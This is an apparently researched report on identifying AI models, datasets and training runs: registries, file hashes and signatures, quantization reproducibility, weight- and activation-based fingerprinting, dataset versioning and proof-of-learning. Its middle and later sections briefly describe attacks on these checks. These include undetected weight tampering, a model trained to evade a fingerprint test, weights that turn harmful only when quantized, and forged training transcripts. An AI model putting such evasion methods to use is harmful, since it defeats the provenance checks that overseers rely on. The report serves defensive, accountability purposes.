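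The operator decides whether a new model needs a new AICID. An operator might register again with every release, or keep the same identifier for years because the changes seem minor. Two papers under one AICID could therefore come from different models. The proposal requires only the date of creation in a record, so a reader could not tell which model wrote the earlier paper unless the registry also kept old versions of the record. The model field also has the usual weakness of a display name, and would be more useful if it held a model identifier from another scheme. AICID exists as an early prototype, and its use by publishers is so far only a proposal.

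### Names already in use

Probably the simplest and most common model identifiers are the paths used by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each path combines an account name and a model name, as in `microsoft/deberta-v3-base`. According to the Hugging Face *Hub documentation*, the site hosts over 3 million models and 1 million datasets. The company ensures that no two accounts have the same name, and account holders name their own models. Uploading a model is enough to give it a path. But the path refers to a repository whose owner can change its files, so the path alone doesn't identify a specific version of the model.

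A package URL can add the missing version. It is a standard way to write the name of a software package so that tools from different suppliers can recognise it. If Northfield had published Alder 2 on Hugging Face, the package URL might be:

`pkg:huggingface/northfield/alder-2@5f3c9a1e0b7d42c68a9f13e5d7b24c6089af31de`

The string after the @ identifies a commit, the state of the repository at one moment. Anyone can write a package URL without registering it, because it only combines names that the platform has already made unique. Ecma International (2025), a standards body, adopted the format in December 2025. Developers use it in software bills of materials, which list a product's components, and in databases of known vulnerabilities. If someone found a flaw in the March release, Quayside could search its component lists for this string. The hospital could do the same only if Quayside had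 given it the string.

A commit may still contain several files. One repository can hold the same model in formats for different programming tools, and a package URL for the whole repository doesn't show which format somebody loaded.

Models can also have DOIs. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing DOI*, registered users can request one for a model or dataset through DataCite after they fill in the metadata. The record includes the web address, version and creation date. Once a model has a DOI, its owner can delete the model only by asking Hugging Face's support staff. The DOI itself is permanent because DataCite's *DOI Persistence* rules out deletion. If Hugging Face closed, the DOI would still exist, but someone would have to host the files elsewhere and update the address.

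The similarly named AIDOI is a separate system. *What is AIDOI?*, from Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) in Qatar, describes permanent identifiers for AI-generated objects and also invites developers to register models and datasets. Registrants must state the data sources, the model's origin and the ratio of AI to human contribution. A record of parent models would be useful in a case like Quayside's. The contribution ratio is much harder to interpret because it has no obvious unit. HBKU promises that the identifiers will survive organisational changes, but names no successor to keep the service running and gives no usage figures.

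### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Root | What it names | What someone checks | If the issuer disappears | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckley and colleagues | A foundation governed by AI offices | Operators, models and systems | Whatever each office requires, possibly including test results | No plan | Proposal |
| Messous | No new root; owners use namespaces they already have | Models | The hash, or the provider's word for a closed model | The name remains, but perhaps no record | Individual draft |
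| Zinky and colleagues | The holder of a domain name | Agents | Up to each name space | Its names stop resolving | Published design |
| Ramil and colleagues | A blockchain | Agents, with a model hash attached | Control of a key, and behaviour | Records last as long as enough computers maintain the ledger | Published design |
| Vidal and Monperrus | A proposed non-profit | AI authors of research | The operator's ORCID login | Others could rebuild it from open data and software | Early prototype |
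| Hugging Face paths and package URLs | Hugging Face | Repositories, or one version of a repository | Control of the account | The strings remain but lead nowhere | In wide use |
| Hugging Face DOIs | DOI Foundation, through DataCite | Models and datasets | That the user has supplied metadata | The DOI remains if the host closes, but the files need a new one | In use |
| HBKU's AIDOI | HBKU | Models, datasets and AI outputs | Provenance details from the registrant | No named successor | Open to registrants |

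Of the proposals, only the Messous draft would regularly compare a model's name with its bytes, and it can't do so for a model behind someone else's API. The systems in wide use identify a model by where its files are stored, which avoids the need for this comparison.

### Who should issue the names

Only governments can make registration compulsory, as financial regulators have done with the LEI. A voluntary scheme for AI would attract mostly developers with little to hide. The main objection to state-led naming is that model weights spread beyond any one government's jurisdiction. If a developer in a country with no AI office releases a model for download, people everywhere can run it, but the developer has no local office to register with and no reason to look for one abroad. Offices in other countries would have to name the model without the developer's help, and two of them might give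 it different identifiers.

A non-profit could accept registrations from any country. Vidal and Monperrus want one to run AICID so that no company, publisher or government can use the registry for its own ends. Its board would include AI developers, publishers and universities, and it would settle disputes. Members would pay annual fees, and lookups would be free. ORCID works in much the same way and had issued over 25 million identifiers by 2025, so this kind of organization can run a large registry. But researchers find ORCID useful because they want credit for their papers, whereas a developer whose model has caused harm gains nothing from a permanent record of it, and a non-profit can't force the developer to create one.

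Hosting platforms don't have to persuade or compel developers to register models, because people name their models when they upload them. A platform also holds the files, so it can confirm that a name matches particular bytes. An office or a non-profit could do this only if developers sent it the weights. But one company sets the platform's rules and can change them for commercial reasons. A platform also can't name models it doesn't host, which excludes closed models offered only through an API.

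Self-issued names cover those models, as well as models that nobody outside a company will ever see. A developer can issue them at almost no cost and without permission. But this puts the developer in charge of evidence that might later be used against it. Northfield could quietly reassign `alder-2` to a different model or scatter one model's incident reports across several names, and no outside body would be required to keep the old records.

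The most practical arrangement is probably for governments to require registration but accept names issued by others. Northfield would name the March snapshot at release, using a DOI or a package URL that includes the commit. An AI office would then enter that name in its register beside Northfield's LEI and a hash of the files. Other offices could use the same name without first agreeing on a global foundation. The offices would need to refuse names that can later refer to a different version, such as aliases and bare repository paths, and to keep their own copy of each record in case the issuer closed.

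## Identifying a model from its files

If an AI office registers Alder 2 with a hash of its files, it can later check whether another copy is identical. Files can support three separate claims: that two copies contain the same bytes, that a particular party signed those bytes, and that one model descends from another. Quayside's 4-bit copy shows why a registry should record these claims separately. The copy descends from Alder 2, but its bytes don't match any file Northfield released, and Northfield never signed it.

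### Hashes and manifests

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Two different files could in principle share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody has publicly shown such a pair for SHA-256. If Quayside hashes its download and gets the hash in Northfield's record, it can safely assume its file is identical to Northfield's.

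*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to hash a 100 GB model. It proposes moving the work to the graphics processors that run the model, and arranging the hashes in a tree so that software rechecks only the parts that changed. A few minutes would hardly matter to a registry, which would hash each model once, but a company that loads dozens of variants a day might be tempted to skip the check.

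Most large models consist of several files. Northfield's release might have two weight files, a configuration file that describes the shape of the network, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. If somebody swapped the tokenizer, the weight files would still have the right hashes but the model might produce nonsense. A manifest covers this case by listing every file with its hash:

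```
config.json                  3b7e…91c4
tokenizer.json               a90d…27f8
weights-1-of-2.safetensors   5c12…e6b3
weights-2-of-2.safetensors   f481…0d9a
```

Hashing the manifest itself then gives one string for the whole model, and a change to any listed file changes that string.

This works only if everyone writes the manifest in the same way. Sigstore's *model_signing*, a widely used open-source library, can hash either whole files or pieces of files, according to its documentation, and the two methods give different lists for the same model. A registry would have to prescribe one method or record which one the developer used. The manifest should also leave out files that don't affect how the model runs. Otherwise Northfield would change the manifest hash by correcting a typo in the readme.

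### Signatures and public logs

An attacker who replaces the files on a download page can usually replace the published hash as well. A digital signature on the manifest protects against this, because the attacker can't produce one without Northfield's private key. The model-signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) uses one signature for the entire manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing a model doesn't change the model's own files. To verify a model, software checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest.

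The user still needs to know that the public key belongs to Northfield. OpenSSF lets publishers use plain key pairs, certificates or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to login accounts. With Sigstore, Northfield's engineer logs in, and the service issues a certificate that links the account to a signing key for a few minutes, so nobody has to guard a key for years. Whoever verifies the model must state which account they expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. If Quayside checked only that somebody had signed the files, an impostor's signature would pass. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, users also rely on Sigstore's own root for the keys that verify certificates and log entries.

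Sigstore records signatures in a public append-only log, so its operators can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. The log can help expose "split-view" attacks, in which a publisher gives one customer a different model from everyone else, but it doesn't prevent them. Northfield could sign two manifests and call both Alder 2. Both signatures would appear in the log, but somebody would have to notice. Google (2025), which helped develop the signing library, therefore slightly overstates the protection when it argues that the log rules out these attacks. The log also helps Northfield, which can watch for signatures in its name that it never made.

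A valid signature proves only who signed the files, not who made the model. Quayside could sign Northfield's original files with its own account, and the signature would pass every check. A dispute over who owns the model would need other evidence.

### Why neither signature covers the quantized copy

People who run open-weight models on their own computers mostly use quantized copies, often made by somebody other than the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied how well an outsider can connect such a copy to its original. They looked at GGUF, a popular file format for quantized models, and llama.cpp, the software that usually produces it. Their description of quantization can be written as

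Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the quantized copy and T is the conversion. W is the original weights. The recipe θ sets the precision of each part of the model, and C is a calibration file, made by running the model on sample text to find out which weights matter most. M covers the tokenizer and other components that are not weights. E is the environment: the version of the software, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and various settings.

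Northfield's signature covers W. Many different 4-bit files could legitimately be made from the same W, so a user can't rely on the signature to decide which of them to accept. Quayside could sign Q, but its signature would be just as valid if it had planted a backdoor in the file. To link Q to W, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the result with Q.

Liu and Tsai examined how often an outsider would have enough information to do this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, dropped two that contained no weights, and examined one file from each of the other 198. None contained enough information to meet their standard for bit-for-bit re-derivation. Of these files, 148 lacked only a record of the environment, which GGUF has no field for. The other 50 also lacked the source weights or the calibration file. Some publishers give part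 of the information in the model card, the description that accompanies a model, but only 19 cards listed the llama.cpp release, and none listed the compiler or processor type.

A missing record doesn't make a file impossible to reproduce. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher who had released the full-precision weights and the calibration files. They compared the weights and ignored the metadata, because the software writes local file paths into it. The results depended on how much they added to the model card and on the type of processor (x86 is common in servers and PCs, arm64 in phones and recent Macs):

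| Information used | Files reproduced on x86 | Files reproduced on arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| Model card only | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Card and full recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Card, full recipe and contraction turned off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The recipe was missing because a label such as "Q4_K_M" names only a standard preset, while the publisher had kept some parts of the newer models at higher precision. Liu and Tsai recovered the real settings from the finished files. They repeated the test on all 23 quantized versions of the smallest model and reproduced every one using the full recipe, but none using the card alone.

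Contraction is a compiler setting that lets a processor calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, instead of rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a processor keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.7. In two steps, 1.69 rounds to 1.7 and the answer is 0. In one step, the answer is −0.01. Quantization software groups weights into blocks and searches for the scale that best fits each block. When two scales are almost equally good, a small rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and therefore the stored weights. Default builds used contraction on arm64 but not on x86.

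The file that failed on both processors came from an older llama.cpp release, which compiles differently depending on the exact processor that builds it. The best attempt matched 170 of the file's 339 tensors (blocks of weights). Two more files failed on arm64 because one tensor in each contained blocks of zeros that the two processors stored differently.

Calibration files were harder to recreate. Liu and Tsai ran the same model on the same sample text, but none of the 186 entries in their file exactly matched those in the published file, although the typical difference was about 0.005%. When they quantized the model with their own file, 141 of 335 tensors changed. A publisher therefore has to release the exact calibration file and record its hash.

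The 0 of 198 figure measures what publishers record. By the researchers' count, someone willing to guess the environment could reproduce at least three of the 198 files. The 7 of 8 figure is encouraging, but it comes from one unusually open publisher, so it doesn't show how many of the other repositories would pass. A model from another developer, IBM's Granite, gave similar results, but the same publisher had quantized it.

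If a verifier accepts a rebuilt copy that is only nearly identical, tampering can hide among the ordinary differences between rebuilds. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could make about two million small, evenly spread changes without exceeding the variation that a verifier would have to tolerate. They also made tiny changes to the stored values for one word, after which the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks detected the changes.

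One recommendation is that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of the inputs, including the recipe, the environment and a hash of the calibration file. Independent parties would then repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a public log. None of the existing specifications examined requires the calibration file as an input. Turning off floating-point contraction has almost no downside. It raised one model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.06%, which was within the margin of error. But llama.cpp did not turn contraction off by default, and a proposed change was still awaiting approval in September 2026.

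An exact match confirms where a quantized copy came from, but it doesn't make the copy safe to use. An attacker can prepare original weights that seem harmless and become harmful only when quantized, and an honest rebuild from those weights would reproduce the harmful copy exactly.

### Testing descent from the weights

Re-deriving a copy requires its maker's cooperation, and a fine-tuned model is much harder to reproduce than a quantized one. If someone uploads a modified Alder 2 under another name, Northfield has to look for traces of the original. A fingerprint is a set of measurements that should stay similar when a model is modified and differ between models trained separately. It needs no preparation, whereas a developer has to plant a watermark before release.

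Weight-based fingerprints compare the stored numbers. Most language models are stacks of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the data that passes through it. In the simplest case, a matrix W_in inside the block spreads the data over a set of hidden units, and another matrix, W_out, brings it back. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the two to get M = W_out W_in. Training gives M a strong component along the identity matrix I whether or not two models are related, so they subtract it:

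R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the number of rows. If M has rows (3, 1) and (0, 1), then tr(M) is 4 and d is 2, so tr(M)/d is 2. Subtracting this from each diagonal entry leaves rows (1, 1) and (0, −1). The method pairs up the blocks of two models and averages the cosine similarity of their remainders. The similarity is 1 when two remainders point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

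Someone can try to disguise a stolen model by shuffling its hidden units, which changes the files but not the model's answers. Shuffling reorders the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out in the same way, so M stays the same. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units in derivatives of four public models, a plain comparison of weights lost more than 93% of its signal, while their score barely changed.

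In tests on 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of small language models, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair in the same set. Another test compared Llama-2-7B with three known derivatives and seven unrelated models of the same shape. Two derivatives scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored only 0.336, but this was still far above the unrelated models, which scored 0.0004 or less. The method works only for models with the same number of layers and the same width, and it can't show which model came first. If Alder 2 and another model had a high score, either could descend from the other, or both could descend from a common parent.

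Other weight-based methods fail sooner. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods, PCS and ICS, and treated a score of at least 0.5 as a match. ICS gave CodeLlama a score of 0.0175. PCS gave scores below 0.03 to versions of Llama 2 that had been pruned (made smaller by removing parts of the network).

### Testing descent from internal activity

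Representation-based fingerprinting runs both models on the same prompts and compares their internal activations, the numbers each layer produces. These fingerprints survive heavy retraining better, but unrelated models can look alike. Tang and colleagues compared 14 source models with 56 candidates from seven families, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. PCS can't read some quantized files, so they tested it on 84 related and 588 unrelated pairs.

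| Method | What it compares | Related pairs missed | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 8.3% | 0% |
| ICS | Weights | 6.1% | 0% |
| REEF | Activations | 0% | 100% |
| CREF | Activations | 0% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Attention patterns | 0% | 71.4% |
| TrFP | Changes between layers | 0% | 0% |

Part of the problem is that the usual similarity measure gives inflated scores when there are few prompts and many activations. With 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976 out of 1. A correction reduced this to 0.001, but seven unrelated language models still averaged 0.69. This is probably because models that learn from similar text represent it in similar ways. A threshold higher than 0.5 would help some of these methods, but not completely. In a smaller test of REEF, one model was closer to an unrelated model than to its own instruction-tuned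 version.

TrFP, Tang and colleagues' own method, measures for each prompt how much each layer changes the activations relative to their size, how that amount differs from the previous layer, and how far the activations have moved from their starting point. It made no errors in the main test, and its lowest average score for a type of modification was about 0.81, for a model that combined the weights of three others. However, it depends on secret prompts. When the researchers trained a model to evade the test, the model's score fell towards −1 on the prompts they used for this but stayed above 0.5 on a private set. A registry that used TrFP would have to hide its prompts, so outsiders couldn't repeat its tests.

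Behavioural fingerprints are meant to capture how a model acts. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) base theirs on refusals. They average a model's activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and the fingerprint is the difference between the two averages. The name is slightly misleading because the test needs access to the model's internals, so it could not run through Northfield's API. The test assigned all 76 derivatives to the correct one of six families. Pruning badly damaged the fingerprint. A pruned Llama 3.1 scored only about 0.3 against its relatives, while quantized copies scored at least 0.96 on average against their base models.

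Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash identify a model by querying it, using a secret question and answer planted before release. In Xu and Sheng's comparison, modified models still gave the secret answer in 52.1% and 58.3% of cases, respectively. Neither method would work on an older model whose developer had planted nothing.

Xu and Sheng's comparison also gives REEF a perfect score, though in Tang and colleagues' test it matched every unrelated pair. Both results can be true because Xu and Sheng asked which of six families each derivative belonged to, and every derivative belonged to one of them, so a method could succeed without ever rejecting a model. They suggest a cut-off of 0.2 for rejecting unrelated models, but checked it on only eight. A registry would constantly receive models with no registered parent, so a method's false-match rate matters more there than its ability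 to pick the best match among six families.

### Screening a new model against a registry

Suppose a registry holds 5,000 models and its test wrongly matches 0.1% of unrelated pairs. A new model unrelated to all of them would get, on average, 5,000 × 0.001 = 5 false matches. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. If the registry also held the new model's real parent, and the test found it, that parent would typically be one of about six matches.

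Comparing all 5,000 registered models with one another would take about 12.5 million comparisons and produce about 12,500 false matches. Hugging Face has far more models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes mapping which models descend from which across the whole platform as impractical with current methods, and the problems of merged models and deliberate concealment as largely unsolved.

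Nobody has shown that a fingerprint achieves even the 0.1% rate. When a test makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. For TrFP's 672 unrelated pairs, that is about 0.45%, or 22 false matches per submission. The uncertainty is greater than this because the pairs came from only seven families. Thakur and Khoury set their threshold at the highest score among n unrelated models, which limits the false-match rate to 1/(n + 1) at best. Their seven unrelated models give a limit of 12.5%, and a limit of 0.1% would require 999 separately trained models of the same shape. The error rates may be much lower than these limits, but the published tests are too small to establish that.

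A registry could still use fingerprints to make a shortlist. It could first exclude candidates that the method can't compare, then run a different kind of test on the remaining matches and ask the submitter for training records. It should not record a model as the parent based on one high score alone.

### A record for Alder 2

The registry's record for the March snapshot could look like this, with shortened hashes:

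| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `ai:50/k4v9t2mx` |
| Display name | Alder 2 |
| Holder | Northfield, with its LEI |
| Object | March snapshot, 16 bits per number |
| Manifest hash | `sha256:7e41…b90c`, computed over whole files |
| Signature | Northfield, with a link to the public log entry |
| Quantized copy | `ai:51/r7d3wq8n`, declared by Quayside, not yet re-derived |
| Possible relative | `ai:51/h2x6p9fc`, fingerprint match only, direction unknown |

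A snapshot has one assigned identifier but a different manifest hash in each file format, so the registry can list several hashes under that identifier.

The last two rows are typed links, which state how two models are related. Other types would include "fine-tuned from" and "merged from", which can have several parents. The evidence to expect depends on the type. An outsider can check a quantized copy by repeating the conversion, and can look for signs of fine-tuning with a weight-based fingerprint. People use "distilled from" for two relationships. Thakur and Khoury's distilled models learned from another model's answers but started with fresh weights, and they scored about 0.002 against their teachers. Xu and Sheng's distilled model inherited its weights from Llama 3.1. A registry should record the model that supplied the answers separately from the one that supplied the weights.

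Quayside would enter the link when it registers its copy, and the registry would show the link on both records. Northfield can't be expected to find every derivative, and it shouldn't be able to remove the link to an embarrassing one. A developer might also claim that its model descends from Alder 2 just to benefit from Alder 2's reputation, so the registry has to record who declared each link and what evidence supports it.

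An investigator with Quayside's 4-bit files could now hash them, find `ai:51/r7d3wq8n` and follow the link to Alder 2. The hospital has only the replies from Quayside's service, so it would still need separate proof that these files produced them.

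## Identifying datasets and training runs

Datasets and training runs need their own identifiers. If investigators suspected that Alder 2 had learned a mistake about drug allergies from its training data, they would need to know which data Northfield used and at what stage of training, and they couldn't learn this from hashes of the model's files.

### Dataset versions

A dataset can have a DOI, but its publisher has to decide which changes call for a new one. For a major content update, DataCite's *Connecting different versions, formats and more with Related Identifiers* recommends a new DOI, with links between the old and new records. For a minor version, DataCite's *Best Practices for DOI Registration* lets the publisher keep the DOI and update its metadata, even when files are added, so one DOI can refer to two different sets of files.

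The research archive Zenodo gives each version of a dataset its own DOI. It also creates one DOI for all versions together, which its help page *What is DOI versioning?* calls a concept DOI. A training record should cite the version DOI, because a concept DOI, like a model alias, doesn't specify which version was used.

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, developed by the machine-learning consortium MLCommons. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant descriptions. According to MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), a description lists the dataset's files and can include their SHA-256 hashes, the conditions of use and the datasets it was made from. The hashes are optional, and publishers can get them wrong. In the specification's first example, the two values labelled SHA-256 have 32 characters each instead of 64.

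Croissant recommends version numbers such as 2.1.3, which separate major changes from minor ones and small fixes. In *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data*, Rauber and Parsons (2025) advise against identifying data by these numbers, because the importance of a change depends on how people use the data. A publisher who corrects one allergy warning would call it a small fix, but that warning might be what the investigators are looking for. Rauber and Parsons have the better argument. A version number is a useful label, but a dataset should get a new identifier whenever its contents change.

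### Data that keeps changing

Some datasets change every day. Croissant's example is a collection of stock prices with one file per year. The publisher can give hashes for past years' files, but not for the current year's file, which grows daily. Croissant also recommends keeping the same version number when the only change is new data. Two developers who train months apart could therefore use different data and cite the same version.

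DataCite's *Citation of dynamic datasets* lists several ways to cite datasets that change over time, including a snapshot, an access date and a stored query. An access date is the easiest to add, but it doesn't let a reader retrieve the data as it was on that date.

The stored query is Rauber and Parsons's solution. Suppose Northfield selects all English-language warnings about antibiotics from a public archive of drug warnings:

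1. The archive keeps the old version of every entry it changes, along with the time of the change.
2. It stores Northfield's query with a timestamp.
3. It sorts the results in a fixed order and computes a hash of them.
4. It assigns an identifier to the query.

To recover the data, the archive runs the query again on the entries as they stood at that time and compares the hashes. If Northfield repeats the query a month later, the archive assigns a new identifier only when the results have changed. The archive doesn't need to keep a separate copy of the data for every user, but it must preserve old entries and keep its stored queries working whenever it changes its software.

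If the law requires the archive to delete an entry, the hashes will no longer match. The investigators will know that something is missing but won't be able to recover it. Rauber and Parsons say the page describing the data should remain even after the deletion.

Developers also collect much of their training data from websites that offer no such service, so they have to save and hash their own copy of that data.

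### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a dataset of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each paired with text. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported links in the dataset to suspected child sexual abuse material, and LAION, the non-profit that published the dataset, withdrew it on December 19, 2023. LAION (2024) puts the number of these links in Thiel's report at 1,008.

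On August 30, 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B from which it had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford Internet Observatory. The new dataset has two versions, both subsets of the original. One leaves out about 65 million pairs, and the other leaves out about 176 million, including most of the sexual content.

These are three different datasets, and a shared identifier would make it impossible to tell which one a developer had used. This matters because cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion remained easily accessible until about the time of the re-release, when the company Runway ML removed it. Anyone looking for affected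 models would have to search for the old dataset's identifier, so a registry should keep that record after the files are gone.

The record must not help people find the illegal images. LAION suggests that anyone with an old copy compare it with the new version and delete whatever the new one lacks. The comparison turns up tens of millions of mostly harmless links, so it doesn't reveal which few led to abuse material.

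LAION-5B contained only links to images, so a hash of the dataset would stay the same if a website replaced an image. In early 2023, LAION computed hashes of the images themselves, which lets developers check what they download. A training record for this kind of dataset should cover the downloaded images as well as the list of links.

### Committing to confidential data

Northfield may not want to publish its training data, but it can commit to the data by publishing a short value that it can't later match to different data. With a Merkle tree, it can then reveal one part of the data without revealing the rest.

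Northfield divides the data into pieces called shards and hashes each one. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the Merkle root, remains. For four shards, where H is the hash function and + means joining two strings:

AB = H(H(A) + H(B))

CD = H(H(C) + H(D))

Merkle root = H(AB + CD)

To prove that shard C was included, Northfield gives an auditor the shard, the hash of D, and AB. The auditor hashes C, calculates CD and then the Merkle root, and compares the result with the published value. With four shards, the proof contains two hashes, and doubling the number of shards adds one more. For 2^20 shards (about a million), it contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

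The auditor also learns the hash of D and could use it to confirm a guess at D's contents if D were a short or well-known document. Northfield can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each shard before hashing it.

The proof establishes that C belongs to the collection Northfield committed to. It doesn't establish that Northfield trained on C, and it cannot prove that Northfield used no other data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, gives the example of a developer who trains first on privately collected data and then on the trust's. The developer's commitment to the trust's data would be valid but wouldn't reveal the private data.

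### What a training-run record contains

A training run is a process and has no bytes to hash, so it needs an assigned identifier. Suppose Eastgate has reserved the prefix `50.217` for Northfield, which can then name its own runs. The record for the first stage of Alder 2's training might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `ai:50.217/p6w3` |
| Responsible party | Northfield, with its LEI |
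| Code | The exact commit of the training software |
| Configuration | Hash of the settings file, including the random seed |
| Data manifest | Merkle root of the shards, and version DOIs for public datasets |
| Starting checkpoint | None; random weights |
| Compute | Total operations, and the number and type of processors |
| Dates | September 2 to November 14, 2025 |
| Output snapshots | Manifest hash of each saved checkpoint |

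A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The starting-checkpoint field connects one run to another. If Northfield had started training Alder 2 from another company's model, the data used to train that model would be part of Alder 2's history, even if Northfield had never seen that data.

### When a run needs a new identifier

A run needs a new identifier when its existing record would no longer accurately describe how the later weights were made.

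A training run should keep its identifier after an ordinary restart. If a power failure stops training at step 41,300, Northfield can resume from the checkpoint at step 41,000 with the same code, settings and data order, and should note the interruption in the record.

Suppose the model's prediction error jumps at step 60,000. The engineers return to step 58,000, remove a corrupted shard and reduce the size of later weight updates. The original record no longer matches the data and settings used from that point, so the continuation needs its own identifier. Northfield could instead add a dated amendment to the original record, but that would become confusing if the company also kept the original run going for comparison.

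Alder 2's full history might then consist of seven runs, labelled P to V here for short:

| Run | Starts from | What Northfield does | Units of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Random weights | Trains on general text | 60 |
| Q | P at step 58,000 | Continues without the corrupted shard | 40 |
| R | End of Q | Trains on computer code | 5 |
| S | End of Q | Trains on medical text | 8 |
| T | Ends of R and S | Averages the two sets of weights | Almost 0 |
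| U | End of T | Trains on example conversations | 1 |
| V | End of U | Reinforcement learning | 6 |

R and S branch from the same checkpoint but use different data, so each needs its own identifier. T is a merge. It uses no data and hardly any compute, so a developer might not think of it as a run. But without a record of both its parents, Alder 2's history would be missing either the code or the medical text. An investigator could use that record to trace the March snapshot back through V, U and T to the medical text in S.

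U and V belong to post-training, the stages that turn a text-predicting model into a useful assistant. Each stage has its own data and method, so it gets its own identifier. In V, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Northfield can't list those answers in advance, so it could identify the questions and the scoring program in the record at the start, then add a hash of the answers at the end.

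Separate identifiers could make a large project look like several small ones, which matters where governments set compute thresholds. A regulator would need to follow the links and add up the compute, counting each run once. In this example, the total is 120 units. Adding the histories of R and S separately would give 220, because P and Q would be counted twice.

### Testing the developer's account

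Northfield writes all of these records itself. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to check that a developer did the training it claims to have done. The developer saves checkpoints, the settings and a list of the data used between checkpoints. A verifier chooses some pairs of consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the results.

Two runs on real hardware rarely give identical weights, so the verifier has to allow for small differences. If W₀ is the earlier checkpoint, W₁ is the reported later one and W₂ is the verifier's result, a later version of the test calculates

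error = distance(W₁, W₂) / average of distance(W₀, W₁) and distance(W₀, W₂)

If both runs moved the weights a distance of 10 and ended 0.2 apart, the error would be 0.02. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen limit.

Jia and colleagues argued that a thief who had only the final weights would need at least as much work to forge a proof as the original training took, because reversing the training steps is at least that hard. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced attacks that avoid this reversal by constructing a false path forward. The thief can choose a supposedly random starting point already close to the final weights, or slightly distort the training examples so that each step moves in the desired direction. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) challenged the method further.

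Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) responded with stronger tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They also took on the more demanding goal of verifying which data produced a model, even when a cheat can use more compute than the original training took. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defines as the settings, the data and the saved weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier needs tests that take less.

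One defence takes away the developer's control over the starting weights and the order of the data. Both come from a random seed, calculated as

seed = H(H(d₁) + H(d₂) + … + H(dₙ) + r)

where d₁ to dₙ are the pieces of data and r is a number the developer chooses, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing one bit of the data changes the starting weights and the entire order. A cheat can't design an example to push the weights in a particular direction, because it has to choose all the data before it knows what the weights will be when the model reaches that example.

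Another defence relies on a model temporarily doing better on text it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this memorization by subtracting the model's error on a passage from its average error on unseen text. If the error is 2.9 on the passage and averages 3.2 on unseen text, the score is 0.3. For real training data, the average score is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model saw that data.

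The same measurement can reveal whether a developer skipped data it claimed to use. Suppose the verifier sets a threshold for improvement between checkpoints so that 10% of unseen passages fall below it. If 5% of the passages in a training segment fall below that threshold, the developer could have skipped at most about half of the segment (0.05 / 0.10).

Choi and colleagues tested these methods mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of text). They detected transcripts that joined two separate runs, because the weights changed abruptly and the model showed no memorization of the earlier data. They also detected fake checkpoints placed between two real ones to hide such a change.

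Secret extra data is harder to find, since the verifier can't test for passages it doesn't know about. Repeating the affected segment exposes the extra data, but the verifier has to choose the right segment. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments. If a developer had added data to nine of them, repeating three at random would include at least one of the nine about 90% of the time. If it had added data to only one, the chance would be 17%. A large addition to one segment makes the weights move unusually far, so the verifier knows where to look, but a modest addition may go unnoticed.

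The lighter tests used 1% of the data and about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Repeating three of the 18 training segments would add about 17% of the original compute. The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's confidential data, code and weights.

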